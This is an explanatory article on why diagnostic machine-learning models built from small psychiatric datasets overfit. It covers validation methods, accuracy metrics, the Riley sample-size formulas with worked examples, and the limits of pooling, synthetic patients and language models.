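# Data selection and overfitting in diagnostic models trained on small psychiatric datasets

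## What a diagnostic model is and how it is tested

A diagnostic model is a rule, learned from data, that assigns a person a diagnosis or a probability of having one. In psychiatry, researchers build these models from brain scans, blood tests, recorded speech, questionnaires and medical records, usually to tell people with one disorder, such as depression or schizophrenia, from people without it. Most of the datasets have fewer than 200 people, so much of the work is finding out whether a model that does well in them will also do well with new patients.

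### Why diagnosis rests on interviews

Psychiatrists have to diagnose depression by asking questions because they have no equivalent of the blood test for diabetes. *Psychiatrists' Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window* (KFF Health News, 2026) contrasts psychiatry with most other specialties, where blood work, imaging or a biopsy can guide the choice of treatment.

The questions follow the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), in which the American Psychiatric Association lists the criteria for each disorder. For a diagnosis of major depression, a person must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure (Brodey, Purcell and colleagues, 2018, *Rapid and Accurate Behavioral Health Diagnostic Screening*). In research, a trained interviewer usually works through such criteria with a fixed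 script. The standard script is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID-5).

No laboratory test can yet replace the interviewer. In Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a former member of the committee planning the next DSM writes that, apart from certain proteins in Alzheimer's disease, no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker (a biological characteristic that a laboratory can measure objectively). According to the article, this is because the biological changes are subtle and hard to separate from family history and trauma. The disorders also overlap, and a diagnosis such as major depression probably covers several subgroups that look alike but arise in different ways.

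According to Nautilus, about 30% of patients with depression have high levels of C-reactive protein, which the liver makes in response to injury and infection. A test for high levels would therefore miss the other 70%. Khalsa, Barch and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* that early findings on this protein and on the stress hormone cortisol did not replicate in larger treatment trials. In *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), the American Psychiatric Association proposes a place for biomarkers in later editions, but KFF Health News reported that the association stressed in its paper on the subject that they are not ready for widespread use.

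If no single marker will do, a combination of many weak ones might. That is the usual argument for a diagnostic model.

### From a table to a classifier

Suppose researchers recruit 40 people with depression and 40 healthy controls, take blood from each, and measure 30 substances in it. This scale is realistic. *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder* (Jentsch, Burger and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by the same researchers with 40 patients, 40 controls, 21 markers in blood serum and 19 in urine. In a case–control design like this, researchers recruit known patients and known healthy people separately and decide how many of each to include. Half the people in this dataset have depression because the researchers chose that proportion, which does not reflect how common depression is.

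The result is a table with 80 rows, one per person. Each of the 30 blood values is a feature, a measured variable that the researchers give to the model. Another column holds the label, which is the diagnosis from the interview, recorded as 1 for depression and 0 for no depression. A model trained on these labels can at best reproduce the interviewers' diagnoses, including their mistakes, and interviewers do not always agree.

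A classifier is a model that sorts people into groups, here depressed and not depressed. Logistic regression is one of the simplest. It multiplies each blood value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Here x₁ to x₃₀ are one person's blood values, b₁ to b₃₀ are the weights, and b₀ is a constant. A second formula turns the score into a probability:

probability of depression = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

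A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives about 88%, and a score of −2 gives about 12%. The researchers train the model by searching for the 31 numbers b₀ to b₃₀ that bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the labels. They then choose a cut-off, often 50%, and count everyone above it as depressed.

Other methods find the boundary differently. A support vector machine places it to leave the widest gap between the two groups, and a random forest uses a vote among many decision trees. These methods still need the same table and the same kind of test.

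### Testing on held-out patients

Before training, the researchers set aside 20 people, ten from each group, as the test set. They build the model using data from the remaining 60, the training set, and use the test set only to test the finished model. The ten patients in the test set are called held-out patients.

Suppose the model correctly classifies 57 of the 60 training people (95%) but only 15 of the 20 test people (75%). Some of that drop may be luck, since each person in the test accounts for five percentage points of accuracy. The more likely cause is overfitting, which means the model learned chance patterns in the training data that do not hold for new people. Perhaps several of the 30 training patients had colds when they gave blood, which raised their inflammatory markers, and training gave those markers too much weight. A model with 31 adjustable numbers can easily fit such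 chance patterns when it is trained on only 60 people.

So the 95% is nearly useless as a forecast. The 75% is a fair estimate for similar people from the same source if there was no leakage, which occurs when information about the test set reaches the model while the researchers are building it.

With only 80 people, setting some aside for testing leaves the model fewer examples to learn from, and the test set is still tiny. Researchers usually address this with k-fold cross-validation, in which they split the dataset into k parts and test each part with a model trained on the others. In five-fold cross-validation, they would split the 80 people into five parts of 16, each with eight patients and eight controls. They train a model on four parts (64 people), test it on the fifth, and repeat the procedure until they have tested every part. Each person then has a prediction from a model built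 without their data.

Leave-one-out cross-validation splits the data into as many parts as there are people. With 80 people there are 80 rounds, and each round trains the model on 79 of them and tests it on the one left out. Cearns, Hahn and Baune (2019) write in *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry* that the method has become popular in psychiatry because samples are so small. But they prefer repeated random splits into training and test sets because, they argue, these give steadier and less biased estimates.

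Five-fold cross-validation trains five slightly different models, and the averaged result measures the training procedure rather than any one model. Researchers who want a model to use normally train a final one on all 80 people, which leaves nobody in the dataset to test it on.

Cross-validation and testing on a single held-out part of the dataset are both forms of internal validation, because the people used for testing come from the same dataset as those used for training. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers apply the finished model, unchanged, to an external cohort, which is a group recruited separately, at another place or time or by another study.

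### Reading the result

Five-fold cross-validation of the blood-marker model might give these counts:

| | Model output: depression | Model output: no depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: depression | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Interview: no depression | 6 | 34 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients the model classifies as patients, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Specificity is the share of controls it classifies as controls, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, here 62 of 80, or 77.5%.

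Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here (70% + 85%) / 2 = 77.5%. This equals the accuracy only because the groups are the same size. Among 40 patients and 360 controls, a rule that labels everyone healthy would be 90% accurate. Its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for guessing.

All four figures depend on the cut-off. If the researchers lower it from 50% to 30%, the model will pick up more of the patients and raise more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient above a random control, with a tie counting as half. With 40 patients and 40 controls there are 1,600 possible pairs. If the patient has the higher score in 1,328 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 1,328 / 1,600, or 0.83. Perfect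 ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5 on average. A model that tends to rank controls above patients has an AUC below 0.5, and in a small test set a worthless model can score below 0.5 by chance, so *Machine learning for immune biomarkers in severe mental illness* (Slatni, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) is slightly inaccurate in listing 0.5 as the minimum.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A doctor who reads "80% probability of depression" on a screen also needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the diagnosis is present. If 20 people each receive a prediction of 80%, about 16 should have depression. Halving all the model's probabilities would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but those 20 people would now each have a prediction of 40%, which is far too low. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*,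 notes that nobody can interpret predicted probabilities without a check of calibration, and that doctors who act on unchecked probabilities risk treating too many people or too few.

### Why the datasets stay small

Most of these problems would shrink if researchers could recruit more people. The first obstacle is the diagnostic interview. The research version of the SCID-5 covers 63 diagnoses, takes an average of 90 minutes and requires considerable clinician training, according to Brodey and colleagues. At that rate, interviewing 80 participants takes 120 hours. For a 2024 study of people who had undergone weight-loss surgery, *Relationship between psychiatric disorders and loss weight among patients*, nine researchers took a SCID-5 course that included 60 hours of practice in rating consistently with one another.

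Questionnaires are much quicker than clinicians' interviews. Patients at a mental health clinic completed Brodey and colleagues' web-based questionnaire in 24 minutes on average, with no clinician in the room. But they designed it to prepare for a clinician's interview. A study that relies on questionnaires alone can include more people, but its labels are less certain.

The measurements are also expensive. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) assumed that an hour of brain scanning costs US$500 to US$1,000, and that overheads such as recruitment and psychological testing add another $500 to $1,000 per participant. An hour-long scan would therefore cost $1,000 to $2,000 per person, or $80,000 to $160,000 for a study of 80 people and $1 million to $2 million for a study of 1,000. Blood markers also require laboratory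 work. Jentsch and colleagues (2026) assessed 34 markers, and reached 280 participants only by combining people from three separate research projects.

Combining data in this way is an obvious remedy, but privacy and consent requirements make it difficult. Individual hospitals and radiology providers see few patients relative to the number needed to train an accurate deep learning model, and *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* names privacy and consent as the most important barriers to sharing images more widely. These barriers apply at least as strongly to psychiatric records, which few people would want an employer or insurer to see. Even with permission, a team has to strip out identifying details and remove the face from each head scan, since it can make the person recognisable. *The Aphasia Recovery Cohort, an open-source chronic stroke repository* describes this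 work as arduous and adds that a team that has paid for its data may see sharing it as helping competitors.

*The status of MRI databases across the world* counted 43 shared collections of brain scans for psychiatric and related neurological disorders. The psychiatric collections were smaller than the neurological ones, and the survey found no open dataset for eating disorders. It suggests that the neurological collections may be larger because doctors already use MRI markers for neurological diseases, which gave them a reason to build large databases.

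Brain-imaging datasets have grown. *Current best practices and future opportunities for reproducible findings using large-scale neuroimaging* puts the typical dataset at 12 participants in the 1990s and early 2000s and at 100 or more in recent years, with a few much larger ones such as the UK Biobank, a British health study whose imaging arm extends to 100,000 people. These large studies are less useful for diagnosis than their size suggests, because they recruit mainly from the general population and so include few people with any one severe disorder.

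Cearns and colleagues point out that larger psychiatric studies have commonly reported lower accuracy than smaller ones, even though a model trained on more people should, if anything, be more accurate.

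## How a model fits noise, and how many patients training needs

The blood-marker model in the example classified 95% of its training set correctly but only 75% of its test set. A gap like that can appear even when the researchers make no mistakes, because a model with enough features can fit any set of labels, including labels assigned by coin toss.

### Enough features will separate any two groups

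If we plot three people as points on a graph of two blood values, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, unless all three points fall on one line. A straight line can therefore reproduce every possible assignment of diagnoses to these three people.

With a fourth person, a straight line can't always separate patients from controls. If the four points form a square with the two patients at opposite corners, no line works. But a line can still reproduce 14 of the 16 possible ways to label the four people.

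A little algebra shows what happens with more people and more features. Suppose there are n people and p features, and the researchers want a linear rule that gives every patient a score of exactly +1 and every control a score of −1. Each person supplies one equation:

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ = +1 or −1

That makes n equations with p + 1 unknown weights. When p = n − 1, there are as many unknowns as equations, and a solution exists for any values on the right-hand side if the people are in general position. This means that nobody's row of values is an exact weighted average of other people's rows (with negative weights allowed). Noisy measurements almost always meet this condition.

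With 79 features, a linear rule can classify 80 people perfectly even if their diagnoses are random. Brain-imaging studies often have far more features than people, because a single scan can supply many thousands of features. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* (Martinotti, Piro and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of people at high risk of psychosis, with samples ranging from fewer than 30 to just over 300 people.

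Perfect separation usually becomes possible well before p reaches n − 1. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labellings a linear rule can reproduce. If coin tosses decide the labels, the chance that some linear rule separates the two groups perfectly is

P = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. This is the same as the chance of getting at most p heads in n − 1 tosses. For 80 people it is about 2% with 30 features, 50% with 39 and 99% with 50. In large datasets the change is abrupt: as *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) restates Cover's result, random labels are almost never separable when there are fewer than half as many features as people, and almost always separable when there are more.

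The training set in the example had 60 people and 30 features, which is at that boundary. If the labels had been random, a linear rule could still have separated the two groups perfectly about 60% of the time. A training accuracy of 95% is therefore no evidence that the markers are related to depression.

One way to detect overfitting is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis. If the model fits the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, its fit is not evidence of a real relationship between the data and the labels. *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making*, a study of brain-cell recordings, used this test because it had expanded its data to many more dimensions.

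### What a thousand noise markers look like

Chance differences between patients and controls can look like signs of illness even when they don't separate the two groups perfectly. Suppose researchers measure 1,000 markers in 40 patients with depression and 40 controls, and none of the markers is related to depression. They test each marker separately and keep those with a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. About 50 of the 1,000 markers will pass, give or take a dozen.

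With groups of 40, a marker passes if the two averages differ by about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The markers that pass differ by 0.52 on average, which would be a respectable effect in psychiatry if it were real. If the researchers add up the 50 markers, counting each in the direction that gives patients the higher score, the differences total 26. The standard deviation of a sum of 50 unrelated markers is √50, or about 7.1, so the groups are 3.7 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them classifies about 97% of the 80 people correctly, but the same rule would do no better than guessing in new people.

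Even when some markers are genuine, most of those selected can be noise. Suppose ten of the 1,000 markers really differ between patients and controls, by 0.4 standard deviations. With 40 people per group, about four of the ten will pass the test, along with about 50 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of the selected markers are still noise.

With 500 people per group, all ten genuine markers pass the 5% threshold. About 50 false ones still pass, since the threshold has not changed, but their average difference is now only about 0.15 standard deviations. A model that weights markers by the size of their differences will rely mostly on the genuine ones. More patients help mainly because chance differences shrink with the square root of the sample size, while real differences do not.

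### Variance and flexibility

Imagine 100 teams that each recruit 80 people from the same population and train the same kind of model. They will get 100 different sets of weights. Statisticians call the spread in the resulting predictions variance. They call it bias when the average of all those predictions is still wrong, for example because the model can only draw straight lines and the true boundary is curved. For predictions on a numerical scale, the two add up neatly:

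expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Irreducible error comes from the part of the outcome that no model could predict from the features. A larger training set reduces variance but not irreducible error. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, add that many machine-learning methods make random choices during training, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Averaging many runs reduces this variation, but recruiting more people does not remove it entirely.

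A more flexible model has lower bias but higher variance. The researchers with 30 blood markers would have to add 435 products to their logistic regression, one for each pair of markers, to account for pairs that matter only in combination. The model would then have 466 adjustable numbers for 80 people. Random forests and neural networks can fit such combinations automatically, whether or not the dataset is large enough to estimate them reliably.

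In *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions*, Zantvoort, Nacke and colleagues (2024) measured overfitting in mental-health data. They had records from 3,654 users of online programmes for preventing eating disorders, and trained six kinds of model to predict who would drop out. Dropout is an easier label to collect than a diagnosis, but the data are of a similar kind, consisting of questionnaires and records of behaviour. They trained the models on samples of different sizes and compared the cross-validated AUC in each sample with the AUC in 731 other users.

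With 100 people, the cross-validated AUC was too high by at least 0.10 in 45% of the results from random forests and 42% of those from AdaBoost, another method built on decision trees. The share was 13% for naive Bayes, a very simple method that treats each feature separately. The average share across all models had dropped to 7 or 8% by 300 people, and such large gaps had mostly disappeared by 500.

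A 2026 study, *Identifying predictors of student depression through validated machine learning pipelines*, shows the same contrast. Logistic regression was 84 to 85% accurate on its training data and 83 to 84% accurate on validation data, while the support vector machine and the random forest had large gaps between training and validation accuracy. A more flexible model can still predict better if the true pattern is complicated and the training set is large enough to reveal it, but 80 people are usually too few.

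### Penalties on large weights

Ordinary logistic regression has no best set of weights when the data are separable. Once a set of weights puts every patient above the cut-off and every control below it, doubling all the weights pushes the predicted probabilities closer to 100% and 0%, which improves the fit, and each further doubling improves it again. The software eventually stops anyway, with probabilities that are far too extreme.

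The usual remedy is a penalty, which makes large weights costly during training. The computer then minimises

training error + λ × (size of the weights)

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression measures size by the sum of the squared weights. The lasso uses the sum of their absolute values, and the elastic net uses a mixture of the two.

The simplest case to work out by hand is linear regression with unrelated features on the same scale. With suitable scaling, ridge then divides every weight by 1 + λ. The lasso moves every weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. The elastic net does some of each. With λ = 0.25 for ridge and lasso, and half that for each part of the elastic net, the results are:

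| Weight without a penalty | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

Ridge keeps every feature but shrinks its weight. The lasso drops weaker features altogether, which is useful when each blood test costs money. When several features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring points in a brain scan do, the lasso tends to keep one of them almost arbitrarily, while ridge spreads the weight among them. All three methods add some bias but reduce variance.

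Penalties make it possible to train a model with more features than people, but they do not remove the sample-size problem. Researchers usually choose λ, the strength of the penalty, by cross-validation within the training set, and a small training set is a poor guide to the right value. In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) point out that when a model fits unusually well by luck, it appears to need little shrinkage, so the penalty is too weak in the samples that need a strong one. They also warn that the lasso may choose quite different features in another sample of the same size.

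In their review, Cearns and colleagues simulated 500 people, six times as many as in a typical small study, with 3,000 features each. Only ten features were related to the label. They selected features with the lasso and trained a linear support vector machine on them, keeping every step inside cross-validation. The AUC was 0.50, so the model performed no better than chance even though the data contained a signal.

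### The sample-size formula

For decades the standard advice was to have at least ten events for every parameter. Events are the people with the outcome, or those without it if they are fewer. Parameters are the weights the researchers consider, including any for features they later discard. By this rule, a model with 20 parameters would need at least 200 patients and 200 controls.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, showed that no fixed ratio works. By their calculation, a model for diagnosing Chagas disease needed only 4.8 events per parameter, and a model for predicting the return of blood clots needed 23. The difference depends largely on how much the features reveal about the outcome. Their main formula is

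n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

Here p is the number of parameters, not counting the constant. S is the target shrinkage factor, the number by which the weights should be multiplied to make them right for new people. An S of 0.9 means the weights are about 10% too large. R² is the Cox–Snell R², which measures how much better the model fits the labels than a rule that gives everyone the same probability.

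The formula follows from a simple fact about noise. Let LR be twice the gain in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed labels) over that constant rule. Adding p useless parameters raises LR by about p on average. The share of LR that reflects something real is therefore about

S = 1 − p/LR

The Cox–Snell R² in the training data is 1 − e^(−LR/n), so LR = −n ln(1 − R² in training). The training value is too high by a factor of roughly 1/S, so the formula replaces it with R²/S. Substituting this into the equation for S and solving for n gives the formula.

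For a model with 20 parameters, a target S of 0.9 and an expected R² of 0.2, the calculation runs:

R²/S = 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2222

ln(1 − 0.2222) = −0.2513

n = 20 / (−0.1 × −0.2513) = 796

With 796 people, LR is about 200, and the 20 parameters would produce about 20 of that, or 10%, from noise alone.

An R² of 0.2 is better than it sounds, because the maximum with equal groups is 0.75. It corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.76 if the scores follow a bell curve in each group, which would be a good result for many psychiatric models in new patients. If R² is only 0.1, training the same 20-parameter model requires 1,698 people.

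Run in the other direction, the formula is sobering. With 80 people and an R² of 0.2, there is room for two parameters. If the researchers use 20 anyway, S falls to about 0.5, so half of the apparent fit is noise and the scores are about twice as extreme as they should be. A patient with a score of 2 would see a predicted probability of 88%, when the right score is closer to 1 and the right probability closer to 73%. (The formula is an approximation and becomes rougher in samples this small.)

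Overfitting is only one of the things that can go wrong, so Riley, Ensor and colleagues combine the shrinkage formula with three other requirements. One of them keeps the average error in the predicted probabilities small:

n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln p − ln e) / 0.544]

where φ is the proportion of people with the diagnosis and e is the acceptable average error. For 20 parameters, an R² of 0.2 and equal groups, the four requirements give:

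| Requirement for the training set | People needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall proportion with the diagnosis to within 5 percentage points | 385 |
| Keep the average error in predicted probabilities to 5 percentage points | 1,118 |
| Keep shrinkage to 10% (S = 0.9) | 796 |
| Overstate the fit, as a share of its maximum, by no more than 0.05 | 468 |

Meeting all the requirements takes the largest of these sample sizes, about 1,100 patients. Researchers who can tolerate less precise probabilities might settle for 796.

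The sample-size calculation depends on a value of R² that researchers have to guess before they have any data. If they take it from an earlier small study with an inflated accuracy, they will plan another study that is too small. For 20 parameters, an assumed R² of 0.5 gives 247 people, about a seventh of the number they need if the true value is 0.1. The researchers planning *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a model of relapse in depression, found no earlier study that reported R², so they used a deliberately cautious value of 0.0945, which requires about 90 people per parameter. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* uses a similar default and gives a figure of 749 people for ten parameters and groups of equal size.

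Shamsutdinova and colleagues distinguish a sample size that reaches a target on average from one that reaches it with, for example, 80% probability. The distinction matters because a research team trains its model on one dataset, which may miss the target even if the average over many hypothetical datasets meets it. In a test case with 17 predictors, an outcome in 25% of people and an AUC of 0.80, they needed 1,439 people for an 80% chance of nearly correct weights. Other published methods gave sample sizes from 1,000 to 15,000 for logistic regression in the same case, because they aim at different targets. It seems best to read the Riley figure as a minimum.

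### Flexible methods need more

The formula applies to logistic regression without a penalty. For other methods, researchers have to rely mainly on simulations. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, an influential simulation study from 2014, found that support vector machines, neural networks and random forests needed far more events per variable than logistic regression. Even with over 200 events per variable, random forests still performed much better on their training data than on new data, although on new data they did about as well as logistic regression.

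Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, asked how much larger the samples should be. They started from the records of 217,216 people admitted to hospital with acute coronary syndrome, using ten predictors and death in hospital as the outcome. They simulated outcomes from a known model, so they knew each person's true probability of death, and trained each method on samples of different sizes.

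In one set of simulations, the true pattern was a logistic regression and the target was an average error of 2 percentage points. With the recommended 1,182 people, logistic regression was off by 1.6 points, boosting by 2.8 and random forests by 3.6. (Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.) With 15,105 people, logistic regression was off by 0.4 points and random forests still by 3.3.

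Logistic regression had an advantage there because it matched the true pattern. When boosting generated the true pattern instead, boosting needed two to three times the recommended sample. Random forests missed the target even when a random forest had generated the pattern and the sample was 12 times the recommended size. In a second dataset, on heart failure, boosting met its target at the recommended size, so the multiplier varies between datasets. Shamsutdinova and colleagues estimate that, averaged across methods, training needs five to ten times as many people as logistic regression does.

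The bad result for random forests was in their probabilities, which they calculate as the share of trees that vote for an outcome. Only 6% of the heart patients died, and often no tree voted for death. In Zantvoort and colleagues' data, 63% of people dropped out, and random forests ranked people very well. A researcher who only needs a ranking can be less strict than one who wants to show doctors a percentage. But nothing in these experiments supports choosing a flexible method because the dataset is small.

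### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes as the training set grows. To draw one, researchers train the model on, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 people, testing it each time on people outside the training set. They repeat each step with different random samples, because a model trained on a single sample of 50 can do unusually well or badly by chance. If the curve is still rising at 400, more patients would probably help. If it has been flat since 200, better features are more likely to help than more patients.

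To estimate performance beyond the data they have, researchers often fit an inverse power law:

error = a + b × n^(−c)

Here a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and c describe how quickly the rest shrinks as the number of people grows. If a is 25%, b is 1 and c is 0.5, the error is 35% with 100 people, 30% with 400 and 27.5% with 1,600. With these values, halving the error above 25% takes four times as many people.

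Zantvoort and colleagues found that the performance of naive Bayes, logistic regression and support vector machines levelled off at about 750 people. Tree-based methods levelled off at 1,000 and a neural network at 1,500. Logistic regression was among the best models in almost every setting. Zantvoort and colleagues propose a minimum of 500 to 1,000 people, but their evidence comes from a single study of dropout, and a diagnosis with a weaker signal could need more.

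A learning curve can also be flat from the start. In the student-depression study, logistic regression did as well with 10% of the training data as with all of it. Training size has also mattered little for models that use brain scans to study depression. If the curve is flat at a high accuracy, a small training set is enough, but if it is flat near 50%, the features contain little information the model can use.

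Extrapolating a learning curve from a small pilot study is risky. The protocol *Development of medical device software for the screening and assessment of depression* describes an earlier study in which 86 people wore a wristband and supplied 241 datasets, from which a model recognised depression with 76% accuracy. From a learning curve, the researchers estimated that about 500 datasets would raise accuracy to roughly 90%. This would cut the error from 24% to 10% with about twice the data. If error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as in the example above, doubling the data would leave an error of about 17%, even if unlimited data could remove all error. The real curve may be steeper, but a curve based on 86 people cannot establish that.

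### Fewer predictors, chosen beforehand

The easiest way to manage with fewer patients is to fit a model with fewer parameters. In the Riley formula, the required sample size is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with five parameters needs a quarter as many people as one with 20, provided that the five carry as much information as the 20. With an R² of 0.2, the five-parameter model needs 199 people.

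Zantvoort and colleagues compared 13 selected measures of user behaviour with a set of 129. Models using the smaller set had an AUC about 0.08 higher with 100 people and 0.03 higher with the full dataset. Adding more than 50 questionnaire items to the 13 measures made predictions slightly worse up to 200 people and slightly better above 500. The choice of features also mattered, as a set of seven simple behaviour measures did worse than the 13 at every sample size.

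If researchers look at 1,000 markers and pick the five that best separate their own patients from their own controls, p in the formula has to be 1,000, not 5, because it counts every candidate. They can use a smaller p if they shorten the list beforehand, based on earlier research, cost or clinical knowledge. They can also compress many features into a few summary scores, as principal component analysis does, as long as they do so without looking at the diagnoses.

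### Pooled cohorts and pretrained models

Unlike the remaining shortcuts, combining datasets from many hospitals adds real patients. It also adds differences between sites, such as the scanners they use, and a model can learn these as if they were signs of illness.

The largest recent test combined pooling with pretraining. A pretrained network has already learned general patterns from a large collection of other data, so researchers can adapt it to their own task with fewer examples than training from scratch would need. For *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (2025), Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues pooled brain scans from 2,772 people with depression and 4,240 healthy controls at 31 sites. They gave detailed maps of the brain's surface to DenseNet, a pretrained image-recognition network, and used a linear support vector machine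 as the simple baseline.

Goya-Maldonado and colleagues expected DenseNet to outperform the simple model. At sites that had supplied no training data, DenseNet's balanced accuracy was 51% and the simple model's was 53%. When the training and test data both included people from every site, DenseNet reached 58% and the simple model 55%. The researchers attribute these higher accuracies to site effects.

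This is strong evidence that a large sample cannot make up for features with almost no usable signal. It is weaker evidence about pretraining itself, because the two models differed in many other ways and pretraining should help most when patients are scarce, which they were not in a sample of 7,012 people. The result does show that we can't assume a pretrained network will beat a linear model just because it has seen more data.

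Other kinds of scan may hold more information. Crema, De Francesco and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder*, review a network trained on brain structure, brain activity and basic personal information from 1,113 patients and 984 controls. Its accuracy was 79% in cross-validation and about 70% in two independent datasets. These results are well above chance, but Crema and colleagues list no simpler model for comparison, so it is unclear how much the network adds. They also mention studies that pretrain a model on a large dataset and then adjust it on a small clinical one. They found almost no truly independent testing in the group of studies that includes this approach.

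### Synthetic patients

A generative model can produce artificial patients who resemble the real ones. It learns how the features vary together in each group, then generates as many new ones from that pattern as the researchers want, so a dataset of 80 patients can grow to 8,000 in minutes.

The generator's only information about depression comes from the same 80 people. Suppose that a few colds had raised the 40 patients' inflammatory markers by an average of 0.5 standard deviations. A faithful generator will reproduce that excess in its 4,000 synthetic patients. The difference was barely significant with 80 real people, but with 8,000 synthetic ones the standard errors shrink and it looks certain. The sample also appears to satisfy the Riley formula, even though the difference is still due to chance. The n in the formula therefore has to be the number of real people.

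Synthetic patients can act as a kind of penalty, because blurring the real data discourages a model from latching onto single individuals. A fair test would therefore put them against ridge regression on the original patients, which is simpler and achieves much the same. They could add real information if the generator had learned from a much larger outside dataset. But Shamsutdinova and colleagues name the lack of large, realistic health datasets as an obstacle to training such generators, and that is the shortage that synthetic patients are meant to solve. (Researchers also create artificial cases to balance a rare class, which raises separate problems.)

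### Language models without training

A large language model can read an interview transcript and estimate whether the speaker has depression, without any training on the researchers' own patients. None of its weights depend on which patients are in the dataset, so it cannot overfit to that dataset. In the formula, p is zero, so the minimum number of training patients is also zero.

In practice, researchers usually still do some fitting. If they try 30 versions of the instructions and keep the one that agrees best with their labels, they have used their patients for training. The same is true if they choose the cut-off or the language model by its results on those patients. If they test on a collection of interviews that has been in use for years, such as the DAIC-WOZ benchmark that Crema and colleagues describe, the language model may also have been trained on its transcripts or labels.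 New, unpublished interviews are a safer test.

The baseline for comparison is a short depression questionnaire with its usual cut-off, which also needs no training. If the language model is no more accurate than the questionnaire in the same people, there is little reason to use it for diagnosis, even if its explanations are fluent.

### The test set does not shrink

Fewer predictors, pooling, pretraining, synthetic data and untrained language models can all reduce the number of new patients a team has to recruit for training, but they do not make a test more precise. All five methods still need a full-sized test set of real patients and controls. Synthetic patients are especially unsuitable as test cases, because a model would only have to recognise depression as the generator simulates it.

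The number of people needed to test a model depends on the AUC, the precision the researchers want and the proportion of people with the outcome. In Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues' heart-failure data, where 11% of patients died, measuring an AUC of 0.81 with a standard error of 0.025 took 719 people, including 80 who died. That gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.86, which is only modest precision. They found that the standard sample-size calculation for test sets worked for tree-based methods as well as for logistic regression. Fewer people would be needed if the groups with and without the outcome were equal in size, but Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

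## Why small test sets give extreme accuracies

The blood-marker model classified 15 of its 20 test people correctly, or 75%. On another 20 people from the same source, the same model might have got 12 or 18 right. Overfitting happens during training, but this error arises when researchers test the finished model on too few people. This error can make a model look better or worse than it is, whether the model is good, overfitted or purely guessing.

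### The error in a measured accuracy

Suppose a finished model has a true accuracy a, meaning that it would classify that share of an unlimited number of similar people correctly. Testing it on one person is then like tossing a coin that lands on "correct" with probability a. With n people, the number of correct answers has a variance of n × a(1 − a). Dividing the count by n gives the accuracy. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is

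standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

For a true accuracy of 61%, a(1 − a) is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238. With 20 test people the standard error is √(0.238 / 20) = 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. With 100 people it is about 5 points. Roughly 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true value:

| People in the test set | Standard error (points) | Where 95% of results fall |
|---|---|---|
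| 20 | 10.9 | 40–82% |
| 50 | 6.9 | 47–75% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 51–71% |
| 200 | 3.4 | 54–68% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 56–66% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 58–64% |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people. Measuring an accuracy of 61% to within 5 points requires a test set of about 370 people. The blood-marker model's accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 10 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 56% and 94%.

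The formula has no term for the number of features, the type of model or the size of the training set. Training on 10,000 patients may well raise the true accuracy, but a test on 20 people will still give a very rough estimate of it. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity are even less precise, because each uses only one of the two groups. With ten patients in the test set, a sensitivity of 61% has a standard error of 15 points.

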